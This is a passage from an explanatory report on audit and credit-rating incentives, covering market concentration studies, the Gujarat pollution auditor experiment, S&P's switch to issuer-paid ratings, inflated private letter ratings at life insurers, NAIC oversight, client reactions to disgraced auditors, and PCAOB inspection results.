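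Australia is now considering similar measures after scandals at several of its large firms. The Big Four audited 96 percent of the country's 200 largest companies in 2022, according to Jha (2026) in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*. The Australian Treasury's options include fully separating auditing from consulting and requiring companies to change audit firms every 20 years. If Australia adopts only the rotation requirement, it may have the same problem as Britain, because a company that must drop one of the four firms has at most three of them left to choose from.

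### Testing whether competition improves audits

Most researchers have compared American cities, because they cannot observe what today's audits would be like with eight large firms. The same four firms operate nationwide, but they work through local offices, and in some cities one or two offices have most of the clients.

Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, found that companies in metropolitan areas with more competition among auditors were more likely to issue restatements because they had misapplied accounting rules. Policymakers had feared the opposite. Opinion shopping could explain the extra restatements because, according to *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, it succeeds mainly in competitive markets.

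Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, also compared metropolitan areas, using data from 2003 to 2009, but reached the opposite conclusion. They studied companies that met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Suppose analysts expect the furniture maker to earn $40 million and it is heading for $39 million. It can close the gap by lowering its estimate of unpaid customer bills by $1 million, if its auditor accepts the change. In cities with more concentrated audit markets, companies were more likely to reach their forecasts with the help of such unexplained estimates (discretionary accruals). This suggests that auditors with less competition were more tolerant of them.

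A third comparison of American cities, *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality* by Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang, contradicts that result. It found higher-quality accounts where the audit market was more concentrated, and concluded that concentration was "not currently a cause for concern".

Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013), in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, compared 42 countries using 55,408 yearly accounts from 1999 to 2007, all from clients of the Big Four (or of Andersen, before it collapsed). They treated accounts as more trustworthy if accruals were small, companies were willing to report losses, and bad news showed up promptly in profits. They also separated two kinds of concentration that people often confuse.

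One measure is the share of companies that the Big Four together audit, which averaged 59 percent and ranged from 17 percent in China to 93 percent in Hungary. In countries where this share was higher, the accounts of Big Four clients were better on all three signs of quality.

The other is how unevenly the large firms divide their clients among themselves. Francis and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one firm has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the index is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52. The accounts were worse where the index was higher. Francis and colleagues suggest that the smaller firms among the four may lack the staff to take a big client from the dominant firm, so the dominant firm has less reason to work hard.

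These results were the same without the American companies, which made up about a third of the sample. The researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between countries, such as a generally honest business culture, so those could not have produced the results. But the results could still have come from changes within a country, such as better enforcement of accounting rules in the same years that the Big Four gained clients.

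On this evidence, Britain's audit market as a whole has the less worrying kind of concentration. The Big Four's shares of FTSE 350 fees in 2024 ranged from 23 to 27 percent, so the index is almost exactly 0.25. But the shares can be far less equal within a single industry. Francis and colleagues measured British industries separately, using the sales of the companies each firm audited, and found that the index averaged 0.42. A bank or an energy company may in practice have only two firms with experience in its industry to choose from.

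### Why the studies disagree

Restatements and accruals are both imperfect signs of a bad audit. A company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error, so the number of restatements depends on how hard people look. If companies in competitive cities change auditors more often, their new auditors may discover more of their predecessors' mistakes. Newton and colleagues' result could then partly reflect better detection rather than worse audits. Accruals can be large even when the audit was good, because fast growth alone can increase them.

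The choice of companies also matters. Boone and colleagues looked at companies that met or beat their forecasts, and some of their managers will have pressed the auditor hard for a favourable estimate. An audit firm with little local competition might be careful in most of its audits but give way in the few where it faces such pressure. Its clients would then have smaller accruals in general, as Kallapur and colleagues found, yet meet their forecasts suspiciously often.

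Concentration is also a poor measure of competition. Two audit offices that compete for every client have a concentration index of at least 0.5, while four equal offices that leave each other's clients alone have an index of 0.25, even though the two compete harder. The research conflicts, and *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* suggests this may be because competition is hard to measure directly. Cities also differ in other ways, and those with many audit offices may have more young companies whose accounts are hard to audit.

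None of the studies shows what would happen if a country had more large firms. Even Andersen's disappearance raised the index that Francis and colleagues used only from an average of 0.63 across countries before 2002 to 0.66 afterwards, because one or two firms already dominated many industries. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) argue in *The State of Audit Quality* that audits of American public companies are better than people think. If so, having only four large firms has done less harm than critics suppose, though audits might still have been better with eight.

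The CMA acknowledged that it had little direct evidence that competition improves audits. It expected an improvement only if regulation made firms compete on what matters to shareholders. Without such regulation, a fifth large firm could help a company find a more lenient auditor as easily as a stricter one. A stronger argument for a fifth firm is that if one of the five collapsed, companies would still have four to choose from, as they do now. This argument does not depend on whether competition makes auditors stricter.

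## Whether a different payer brings stricter judgments

Adding or removing competitors changes how many experts a company can choose from, but the company still chooses. The other obvious reform is to have someone else choose the expert, pay the expert, or both. Researchers have had few chances to test this because the party being judged pays for nearly all audits and most ratings.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

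The best test took place at factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules look strict. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes them. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, an audit firm can audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

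Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and changed the system for those plants in 2009 and 2010:

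- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditors from a common fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

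These checks made routine fraud hard to hide. If an auditor invented its readings at ten plants, each with a one-in-five chance of being checked, it would have only about an 11 percent chance of avoiding every check.

In the second year the engineers also took readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

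Six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depended on the others. If engineers had checked the readings but plants had still hired the auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business. If the researchers had assigned auditors but nobody had checked their readings, an auditor could have taken a bribe, or kept the fee and invented the readings. The higher fee can't have achieved much by itself, because it was only about 21,000 rupees more than before, and honest work added an estimated 26,000 to an auditor's costs.

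Auditing and credit rating differ from pollution measurement in how soon anyone can check the results. An engineer can measure a plant's waste water again ten days later. A second accountant could recount the stock in a warehouse, so something like the Gujarat system might work for part of a company audit. A rating is a forecast, and a second agency can only make another forecast, which may contain the same mistake. Assigning agencies at random would remove the reward for pleasing issuers, but without prompt checks it might not give the agencies much reason to be accurate.

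### When S&P began to charge companies

The history of credit ratings provides a rougher test. S&P decided in 1968 to charge municipal issuers, but it did not charge companies until July 1974, four years after Moody's. During those four years, both agencies rated many of the same corporate bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's grades for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. At first S&P gave the same bonds lower grades than Moody's did. After S&P began to charge issuers, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's graded the same bonds throughout, a change in the economy or in bond quality is an unlikely explanation. The SEC's 1975 capital rule, which made good grades more valuable, applied to both agencies' ratings.

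S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, the equivalent of one bond in five moving up a category. The increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Another explanation is that S&P learned more about companies once they were clients and corrected grades that had been too harsh. In that case, companies that paid small fees should also have received somewhat higher grades, but Jiang and colleagues found no such increase. Their comparison still can't show which grades were more accurate, since a lower grade is not necessarily a better one.

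The effect was also small compared with the inflation of CDO ratings in the 2000s, although issuers paid in both periods. The change of payer probably made S&P somewhat more lenient, but the later errors must have had other causes too.

### The American plan to assign ratings

The United States came close to trying random assignment for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker. The amendment would have created a board, overseen by the SEC and made up mostly of investor representatives, to choose which agency gave each new structured security its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or sent more work to agencies with better records.

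Under the plan, issuers would still have paid for ratings, but they would not have chosen the agency that gave the first rating. A bank that disliked the assigned agency's demands could not have avoided that agency's rating by going to a rival. It could still have bought a second, more favourable rating, but investors would have seen both.

Opponents warned that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, a problem Bolton and colleagues had also noticed with guaranteed fees. Opponents also feared that investors would take the board's choice as a sign of government approval.

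Section 939F of the final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the proposed board for two years and then create it, unless the SEC found a better alternative. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 without endorsing the plan and suggested a public round table, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never set up the board, so it is still unknown whether assigned agencies would have been stricter or merely less diligent.

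### How a better grade saves an insurer money

A private letter rating goes only to the party that paid for it and a few others. Often the investors who hold the debt pay for the rating. American life insurers hold hundreds of billions of dollars of debt with such ratings.

A life insurer invests its customers' premiums and may not have to pay their claims for decades, so regulators require it to hold capital, or owners' money, against each investment. States regulate insurance but coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under those rules, a bond with a worse grade requires more capital, and a private grade normally counts the same as a public one.

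Suppose a life insurer lends the furniture maker $100 million. The insurer must hold about $6 million of capital against the loan if it is rated BB-minus, but only about $1.5 million if it is rated BBB. If the loan deserves a BB-minus and an agency grades it BBB, the insurer frees $4.5 million, which is worth $270,000 a year if owners' money costs six percentage points more than borrowed money. The insurer's own analysts may know the loan is risky, so the insurer can still charge the furniture maker a BB-minus interest rate.

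Until 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six classes, and BB-plus and BB-minus bonds both carried a charge of 4.46 percent. It then introduced 20 classes, which cut the charge for BB-plus to about 3.2 percent and raised the charge for BB-minus to about 6 percent. As a result, a grade one or two notches too high could save money even within what had been a single class.

### How fast private ratings grew

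Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School studied these ratings in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026). Drexler and Polacek used similar filings to examine the same market in *Market Knows Best* (2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

Li and colleagues found that life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, and Drexler and Polacek put the 2025 figure at $478 billion. Li and colleagues report this as 12 percent of insurers' bond portfolios, which come to about $3.9 trillion on their figures. Drexler and Polacek report 8 percent because they divide by all general account assets, about $6 trillion, which also include mortgages, cash and other investments.

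Most of the private ratings that life insurers use come from Egan-Jones, KBRA (Kroll) and Morningstar DBRS, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller specialists rose from about 2,000 to 7,000.

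Insurers that use private ratings say they do so to keep sensitive information confidential. To test this, Drexler and Polacek calculated how much the new classes would raise or lower each insurer's capital charges, based on the bonds it held in 2017, when the NAIC published its proposal. If confidentiality were the only motive, insurers facing higher charges should not have bought more privately rated debt than the others. Among insurers with more than $1 billion in assets, those facing higher charges did buy more, beginning as early as 2018. The difference peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025.

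Insurers owned by private equity firms also used private ratings more, but other insurers use them too. Massachusetts Mutual, which says it has invested successfully in private credit for more than five decades, has private ratings on 24 percent of its rated credit.

### How far the grades were too high

Li and colleagues counted how often insurers recorded an impairment, meaning that they no longer expected to recover the full value of an investment. Privately rated debt was about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated debt with the same grade. They estimate that private grades were two to three notches too high, so a private BBB carried about the same risk as a public BB-plus or BB. Agencies also downgraded privately rated debt less often, although it did worse. The Royal Gazette notes that the loss rates were below 1 percent, but that these were fairly good years for borrowers.

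Drexler and Polacek started by comparing interest rates. At the time of purchase, privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar terms. That is about the usual gap between bonds rated A-minus and BBB-minus, which are three notches apart, so the private grades might seem three notches too high.

Part of the extra interest, however, compensates investors for the difficulty of selling the bond, which credit ratings aren't supposed to measure. Drexler and Polacek used bonds that insurers had sold to estimate that selling a whole issue cost the equivalent of 0.47 percentage points more in yield when the rating was private. On that estimate, illiquidity accounts for a little over a third of the gap. The private rating may itself make a bond harder to sell, since other buyers can't see the rating or may not trust it.

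Drexler and Polacek also found that privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable publicly rated bonds, equivalent to about one notch of rating inflation. For investment-grade bonds alone, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches. These estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. They also counted a bond as defaulted when it fell into the NAIC's lowest class, which includes bonds close to default. If private agencies are slow to downgrade, as Li and colleagues found, this measure may miss some failures among the bonds they rate.

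When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid similar interest, instead of bonds with similar grades, the difference in defaults almost disappeared. Buyers had apparently recognised the extra risk and charged for it, so the private grades probably did not mislead them. But the regulators' capital rules were based on the grades and did not account for the higher interest.

### Who pays and who gains

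Drexler and Polacek found this inflation "even though investors were paying for the rating." Earlier research, including the comparison of S&P with Moody's, had generally found that agencies paid by investors were stricter. Investors may not have paid in every case, since KBRA's general disclosure lists issuers and underwriters as well as insurers among its payers, and issuers may pay for some private ratings. But an insurer gains from a high grade whoever pays, so having the insurer pay instead of the borrower would not remove the incentive to inflate ratings.

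The insurer in the example wants to know whether the furniture maker will repay, but it can ask its own analysts. It needs the agency's grade to satisfy the capital rule, and a generous grade lets it do so with less capital. If the loan fails, the insurer's owners lose money first. If the losses are large enough, they could also reach people who bought life insurance or annuities and had no say in choosing the agency.

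Before 1974, S&P sold the same grades to all its subscribers, who presumably wanted different things from them. Rules already confined subscribing banks to investment-grade bonds, but a bank that hoped for a higher grade on one bond could not easily have taken that bond to another agency and kept the answer private. An insurer with a private letter rating can go to another agency and keep the result private, so it has the power over the agency that an issuer usually has.

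The Gujarat experiment separated these roles more completely. The plants still wanted lenient reports, but they could not choose an auditor or withhold its fee. An auditor could profit from leniency only by taking a bribe, and the engineers' checks made that risky. A reform that changes only the payer can fail if the new payer also benefits from a lenient judgment, as it may when rules reward high grades.

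### KBRA's reply

The agencies reject the Columbia findings. Morningstar called the conclusions "severely flawed", and Egan-Jones declined to comment. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) set out KBRA's reply under the title "Much Ado About Nothing". They make several objections:

- An impairment is an accounting decision, not a default or a downgrade, and an insurer can record one on a bond that never defaults.
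- Li and colleagues counted a one-dollar impairment the same as a multimillion-dollar one.
- They inferred the size of the inflation from impairments instead of observing it, and then applied a two-notch correction to every privately rated bond.
- They did not know which agency had rated each bond, so they could not tell a strict agency from a lenient one.
- They suggested that the agencies most active in private ratings had less experienced analysts, but did not show that experience improves ratings. KBRA points out that the older agencies had many experienced analysts before 2008.

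KBRA also argues that the problem would be small even if Li and colleagues were right. They estimated that accurate grades would require life insurers to hold up to $4.5 billion more capital. Cox and colleagues put the figure at about $4 billion, or roughly 0.5 percent of the industry's capital. KBRA says it uses the same methods and committees for private ratings as for public ones.

The objection about unidentified agencies is strong. If one agency had been very lenient and the other two strict, the average could look much the same, and the strict agencies would be blamed for their rival's leniency. Drexler and Polacek also report results for private ratings as a group, so their study does not answer this objection. But the study, published three months after KBRA's reply, does weaken the first objection, because they found inflated grades using a measure much closer to default.

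The two studies disagree about which private ratings are inflated. According to KBRA, the Columbia team's strongest results come from junk-rated debt, which makes up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. Drexler and Polacek, however, found a large difference among safer bonds and none among riskier ones. The two studies used different measures, which may explain the conflict. For now, the evidence better supports the claim that private ratings are too high on average than any claim about which ones are too high.

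KBRA is probably right that the missing capital would not endanger the industry in ordinary years. If the shortfall grew in proportion, even an insurer that used private ratings twice as much as average would be short by only about 1 percent of its capital. But the estimate comes from good years and is little guide to how these bonds would do in a severe recession.

### The commissioners' withdrawn study

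The NAIC had reached a similar conclusion earlier, from a much smaller sample. Its Securities Valuation Office grades some investments, and its analysts looked at 109 securities that moved from that office to a private agency in 2023. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that about 97 percent received a better grade from the agency and that the average difference was 2.74 notches.

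These figures alone do not prove that the agencies were lenient. An insurer has little reason to pay for a private rating unless it expects a better grade, so nearly all the securities that moved would show an improvement even if the agencies and the NAIC's office were equally strict on average. If both make independent errors with a standard deviation of s, and insurers move only the securities that will gain, the private grades would be 1.13s higher on average. A difference of 2.74 notches would then require each side's errors to have a standard deviation of about 2.4 notches, which is large but possible for complex securities that rarely trade. Rating shopping could therefore account for much of the difference, though the capital requirement would be too low whether the cause was shopping or leniency.

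On 15 May 2025, after objections from the industry, NAIC (2025) announced that it had removed the report from its website for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis" and was considering how people might misconstrue its information. The announcement identified no error in the figures. By June 2026 the NAIC had not published a new version.

Rating agencies kept arguing about the study after its withdrawal. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* quotes an accusation that Fitch had compromised its integrity by using the figures to win business in private credit. Fitch answered that it had relied on the NAIC's published data, including earlier studies with similar conclusions, and would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new information. Fitch had an interest in casting doubt on the specialists, but this is also a rare case of a large agency publicly questioning its rivals' ratings. Fitch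 could do so more easily because the specialists had taken most of the new business.

### The power to contest a rating

Regulators have since gained the power to overrule a grade. The NAIC approved this power in August 2024, effective 1 January 2026. KBRA wrote in June that its introduction had been delayed, and in August the NAIC heard that its ability to use the power was operational. IR+M's *Heard in the Hallways* (2026) explains that this referred to the underlying technology. Regulators have therefore formally had the power since January, but they apparently lacked the means to use it until the summer.

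A challenge begins when a state regulator or a valuation office employee flags a doubtful rating. The office studies the security, discusses it with the insurers that hold it, and forms its own opinion. It can compare the rating with other agencies' ratings of similar securities, and the bond's yield with those of bonds in the same class. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the office can ask for the rating's removal only if its own opinion differs by three notches or more. Regulators make the final decision, and insurers can appeal.

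The NAIC expects "very limited use of this authority", only in the most egregious cases. The three-notch threshold will also leave much of the inflation the researchers found uncorrected. If private grades are typically two notches too high, even a regulator who agreed with the researchers would have no grounds to act on a typical bond. The threshold does protect honest agencies from having a rating rejected over an ordinary difference of opinion.

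Milder rules may already have had some effect. Since 2022, insurers have had to give the valuation office a report explaining each private rating. From 2024, a bond without such a report could be treated like one rated CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8 percent. For the furniture maker's $100 million loan, the insurer would have to hold $23.8 million in capital instead of $1.5 million. Drexler and Polacek think this rule and the coming power to challenge ratings may explain why, by 2025, the insurers hit hardest by the new charges no longer used private ratings more than others did. Or those insurers may simply have finished adjusting their portfolios.

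In a September 2026 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked about gaps in its oversight of insurers, the NAIC defended state regulation and cited its power to challenge ratings. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) also reports Marc Rowan's warning that states might be tempted to loosen their rules to attract insurers. Rowan heads the investment firm Apollo, whose own insurance affiliate relies heavily on private ratings. If he is right, some regulators could also gain from leniency.

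The NAIC is also considering whether to vet the agencies themselves, and might stop accepting ratings from those with persistent problems. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) describes about 90 pages of comments on the draft plan. Fitch wanted the NAIC to judge agencies by their past default records. KBRA objected to treating a difference between agencies' ratings as evidence of poor analysis, and S&P warned that agencies might start copying one another to avoid standing out. Regulators said in August that they would take no action until they had a revised draft.

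S&P's warning matters because agencies can agree more closely and still all be wrong, as they were about mortgages. Comparing a bond's rating with its yield avoids that problem if investors have judged the risk for themselves, as they seem to have done with privately rated bonds. The comparison would have worked less well before 2008, because the CDOs whose ratings Griffin and colleagues found most inflated paid no more interest than other CDOs.

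## Whether lenient experts are caught and punished

Leniency is a bad strategy for an expert if it later loses more business than it wins, no matter who chooses the expert. The argument that reputation keeps auditors and rating agencies honest assumes that clients leave a firm once its leniency comes to light, and that they don't leave a firm for being strict. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on auditors.

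### What Andersen's other clients lost

If investors trust a company's accounts partly because of its auditor's reputation, the company's shares should fall when that reputation is damaged. On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) examined how the shares of Andersen's other large clients moved over three days. The 284 companies lost about 2 percent of their market value, an average of $37.1 million each and more than $10 billion in all, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost 4 percent.

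Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, doubted that Andersen's name had caused the losses. Oil prices fell sharply in the same days, and Andersen's clients came from a different mix of industries than its large rivals' clients. Suppose energy shares fall 6 percent and all others fall 1 percent. If half of an audit office's clients are in energy, its clients lose 3.5 percent on average. If only a tenth are, they lose 1.5 percent, even if investors never think about auditors. Nelson and colleagues found that oil prices and the mix of industries explained why Andersen's clients did worse than its rivals' clients, and why the Houston clients did worst. They also found little sign that investors had marked down Andersen's clients around two other Enron-related events.

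Some studies did find such losses, including a study of Andersen's clients outside the United States. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, looked at the days around the indictment in March 2002. But by then clients also faced the cost of replacing an auditor that might not survive, so a fall in their shares is weak evidence that investors distrusted the old audits. The shares could also have fallen because American investors can sue an auditor over bad accounts, and a ruined firm can't pay them.

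### When clients leave a disgraced auditor

Japan offered a cleaner test, because investors there hardly ever sued auditors. ChuoAoyama, a member of PwC's international network, was one of the country's largest audit firms. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, and three ChuoAoyama auditors admitted helping. In May 2006 the regulator ordered the firm to suspend its audit business for two months. In *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) counted ChuoAoyama's listed clients each year. The last two figures include clients of Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC set up in 2006 to do higher-quality work.

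| Year ending in March | Main events | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Kanebo investigates its own accounts | 471 |
| 2006 | Prosecutors search ChuoAoyama and indict three of its auditors | 469 |
| 2007 | Regulator suspends the firm | 362 |
| 2008 | Firm closes after a second scandal | 75 |

Nearly a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left in the year of its suspension, while other large Japanese audit firms typically lost about 1 percent a year. Larger and faster-growing companies, which need investors' trust more, were more likely to leave. Different partners signed the departing clients' next audits, so the clients were not simply following their accountants to new firms. They also did not seem to expect ChuoAoyama to collapse, since departures stopped once the suspension ended and the second scandal came to light only in December.

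So clients do punish a bad auditor, but in this case they waited for the regulator to act. The delay looks a little longer than it was, because Japanese companies usually change auditors around their June shareholder meetings and the prosecutors' search came in July 2005, just after that year's meetings. But Kanebo had revealed the size of the fraud in April, in time for the June meetings, and hardly any clients left. The suspension also made leaving easier, because many clients had to look for a temporary auditor anyway. Share prices reacted only slightly to the whole series of events.

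Andersen's clients were slow to leave too. Skinner and Srinivasan cite a study that found that 95 percent of those that left did so after the indictment. Some may have wanted to leave sooner, since few companies would change auditors in January or February, in the middle of the yearly audit. In Britain, a study of audit failures between 1987 and 1994 found that clients generally did not drop the auditor. But KPMG's German firm lost an unusually large number of clients after a fraud at the technology company ComROAD.

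PwC's more recent loss of clients in China may have had little to do with investors' trust, although it looks like severe punishment by clients. PwC had audited Evergrande, a property developer that defaulted in 2021. The Irish Times (2024) reported that in about six months of 2024, PwC's mainland firm lost clients that had paid at least 561 million of the 869 million yuan it earned the year before from auditing companies listed on mainland exchanges. These clients left before the finance ministry suspended the firm for six months that September and said the firm had known of major misstatements, according to Fortune (2024). But Insurance Journal (2024) reported that they were mainly state-owned or state-backed and left after regulators began to investigate, so they had reason to avoid an auditor that the state was investigating.

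### The price of strictness

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors of larger American listed companies have also had to say publicly whether the company's safeguards against accounting errors work. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, it issues an adverse opinion on internal control. The opinion embarrasses the managers, but it is a sign of good auditing, because the auditor looked hard enough to find the problem and told investors.

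Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, asked whether auditors gain or lose business by issuing adverse opinions. Companies that receive one often fire their auditor, so Cowle and Rowe excluded those departures when measuring each audit office's growth. Offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly. Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* reports the published estimates as 2.8 percent lower growth in clients and 4.2 percent lower growth in fees. The effect was stronger when the criticised company was well known, and offices that later issued fewer adverse opinions recovered some of the lost growth.

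This increases what an auditor can lose by refusing to be lenient with a client. Suppose an office has 50 clients that each pay $1 million. If it gives one of them an adverse opinion and the client leaves, it loses $1 million. If the opinion also drives away other companies that account for 4.2 percent of its fees, it loses another $2.1 million. Leniency would then save the office $3.1 million, about three times that client's fee.

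Slower growth has other possible causes. An office that finds a serious weakness may need more staff for that client, leaving fewer for new ones. It may also turn risky companies away. In an earlier draft, Cowle and Rowe (2019) found that the clients of offices that issued many adverse opinions became less risky over time. This could be because the offices were choosier or because risky companies avoided them. The draft has better evidence for avoidance, since clients that left these offices were more likely to move to offices that issued few adverse opinions.

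The draft also cites research showing that an audit office loses local market share after a client restates its accounts. Companies therefore seem to avoid auditors with a record of errors as well as those with a record of criticizing clients. They penalize criticism within a year or two, but they can penalize an error only if somebody discovers it.

### What the rating agencies paid

Issuers kept hiring the rating agencies after 2008, so most of the punishment came from governments. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. That was about 27 percent of its parent company's 2014 revenue and more than half of the ratings business's revenue that year. S&P acknowledged that concern for its relations with issuers had influenced its decisions about when to update its CDO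 model, but it did not admit breaking the law. In January 2017 Moody's settled similar claims with the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia for $864 million, about 24 percent of its 2016 revenue.

These are large sums for one year, but the agencies had profited from the boom for several. The three big agencies' revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007. If it rose steadily, they took in roughly $9 billion more over those five years than they would have at the 2002 level, and the two settlements come to about a quarter of that. Some of the extra revenue covered costs, and much of it came from honest work, so the settlements may have taken back a larger share of the profit from lenient ratings. But they came eight to ten years after the worst of those ratings, so an agency discounting at 10 percent a year would have valued them at less than half their face value.

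Regulators acted faster over "fusion" deals, the commercial mortgage securities for which S&P eased its criteria in 2012. In January 2015 S&P paid about $77 million to the SEC and two states and agreed not to rate such deals for a year. Such a ban hurts an agency in the market where it was trying to win business.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for well over 90 percent of outstanding ratings from registered agencies, according to the SEC's yearly counts, about the same share as before the crisis. Moody's revenue reached about $7.1 billion in 2024, nearly twice what it was when it settled, although some of the growth came from its data business.

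### What Congress added for auditors

For auditors, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 relied less on reputation. An audit firm may no longer keep an audit client's books, design its accounting systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, a service Andersen had provided to Enron. It may still sell the client tax advice if the client's audit committee, which is made up of independent directors, approves. That committee, rather than the managers, now hires, pays and oversees the auditor. This weakens the managers' influence over the auditor, but committees have evidently not removed the reward for leniency, because the findings on opinion shopping and on adverse opinions both come from after the reform.

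The Act also created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. Before then, the large firms inspected one another under a system called peer review. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and passed it.

PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They pick some audits at random but most for their apparent risk. They review the working papers for these audits and publish a report on each firm. Because inspectors see papers that investors never do, they can find a weak audit years before a bankruptcy exposes it.

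The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. For example, the furniture maker's auditor might have accepted the managers' estimate of unpaid bills without testing the customer data behind it. Inspectors would count that as a deficiency even if the estimate later proved right. The PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on KPMG that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated.

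The board published its latest reports on 13 August 2026. The table shows the percentage of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency in each year's inspections. The figures come from Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| EY | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 |
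| PwC | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Big Four together | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 |
| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 |

Inspectors reviewed 312 audits by these six firms in 2025 and found 39 deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the industry, says only one of the 312 led to a restatement. That suggests most of the deficient audits did not miss a serious error, though companies restate only errors that someone finds.

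### Better audits or softer inspection

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is by George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years. He calculates that if nothing had changed, a drop in deficiencies as large as the Big Four's from 2024 to 2025 would occur by chance about one time in 14,000. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the drop could still reflect a change in which audits the inspectors picked or what they counted as a deficiency.

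There are good reasons to think audits improved. Rates had already fallen in 2024, under a tougher board. During the 2025 inspections, the acting chair, George Botic, told Thomson Reuters he was certain rates would fall again, though he could not yet say how far. The current chair took office only in February 2026. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and BDO and Grant Thornton also improved.

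Kramer accepts that some improvement is plausible but doubts its size. He estimates that the Big Four's rate would have been 14 to 17 percent instead of 8 if earlier trends had continued. A year earlier the board had published a study explaining the firms' progress, but this time it did not explain a much bigger change. In 2025 it dated all four reports the same day, but in 2026 it dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July.

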